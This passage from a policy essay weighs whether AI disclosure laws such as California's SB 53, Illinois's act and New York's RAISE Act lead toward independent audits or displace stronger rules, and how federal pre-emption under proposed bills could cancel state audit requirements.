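Illinois is the best evidence for the view that disclosure is a first step toward outside checks, though it fits that view imperfectly. Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the breach can't explain it. But Illinois had no earlier disclosure law and adopted disclosure and audits together, so it didn't need to try disclosure alone first. California's law may have helped by providing thresholds and definitions to copy.

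Most of the later steps followed the breach: OpenAI's request, the accord, the November assessments and California's new recommendations. But the public did not learn of the breach through SB 53, so there hasn't yet been a real test of whether mandatory reports lead to stricter laws. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the incident was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

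The federal government also turned to strong controls without first passing a disclosure law. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in a personal capacity, recalls that some officials had considered state transparency laws a bigger threat than catastrophic risk from AI. By June 2026, he argues, the administration was in effect requiring approval for new models. De Mooy lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither the companies nor the public knew what standard a model had to meet. Fear of a capable model can evidently lead to strict rules quickly, but Ball's account suggests that officials will make them badly if they lack technical staff and published standards.

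Some evidence also suggests that disclosure rules can replace stronger ones. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment that aligned the act with California's SB 53 removed that ban. SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a weaker, ready-made alternative, although without it she might have vetoed the original bill.

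SB 53 can't have displaced SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the general shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and found the same shift in a Michigan proposal. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly, Newsom called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors but wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI was developing. SB 53 was what could pass after the veto, and nobody knows whether a stronger bill would have passed in its place.

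Substitution could do the most damage through federal pre-emption. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), the June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have nationalised the states' approach and overridden state rules for three years. At a panel that Keith covered, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the same event that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Pritzker also wants federal law to build on what the states have done.

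A federal law could be a step forward if it required an outside check. The FRONTIER Act would require independent evaluation as well as transparency and incident reporting, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). That is more than California requires now. The danger is a federal law that copies the disclosure duties, leaves out the outside check and stops states from adding one. Illinois does not require its first audits until 2028, so if Congress passed such a law in 2027, it could cancel the requirement before any audit was due.
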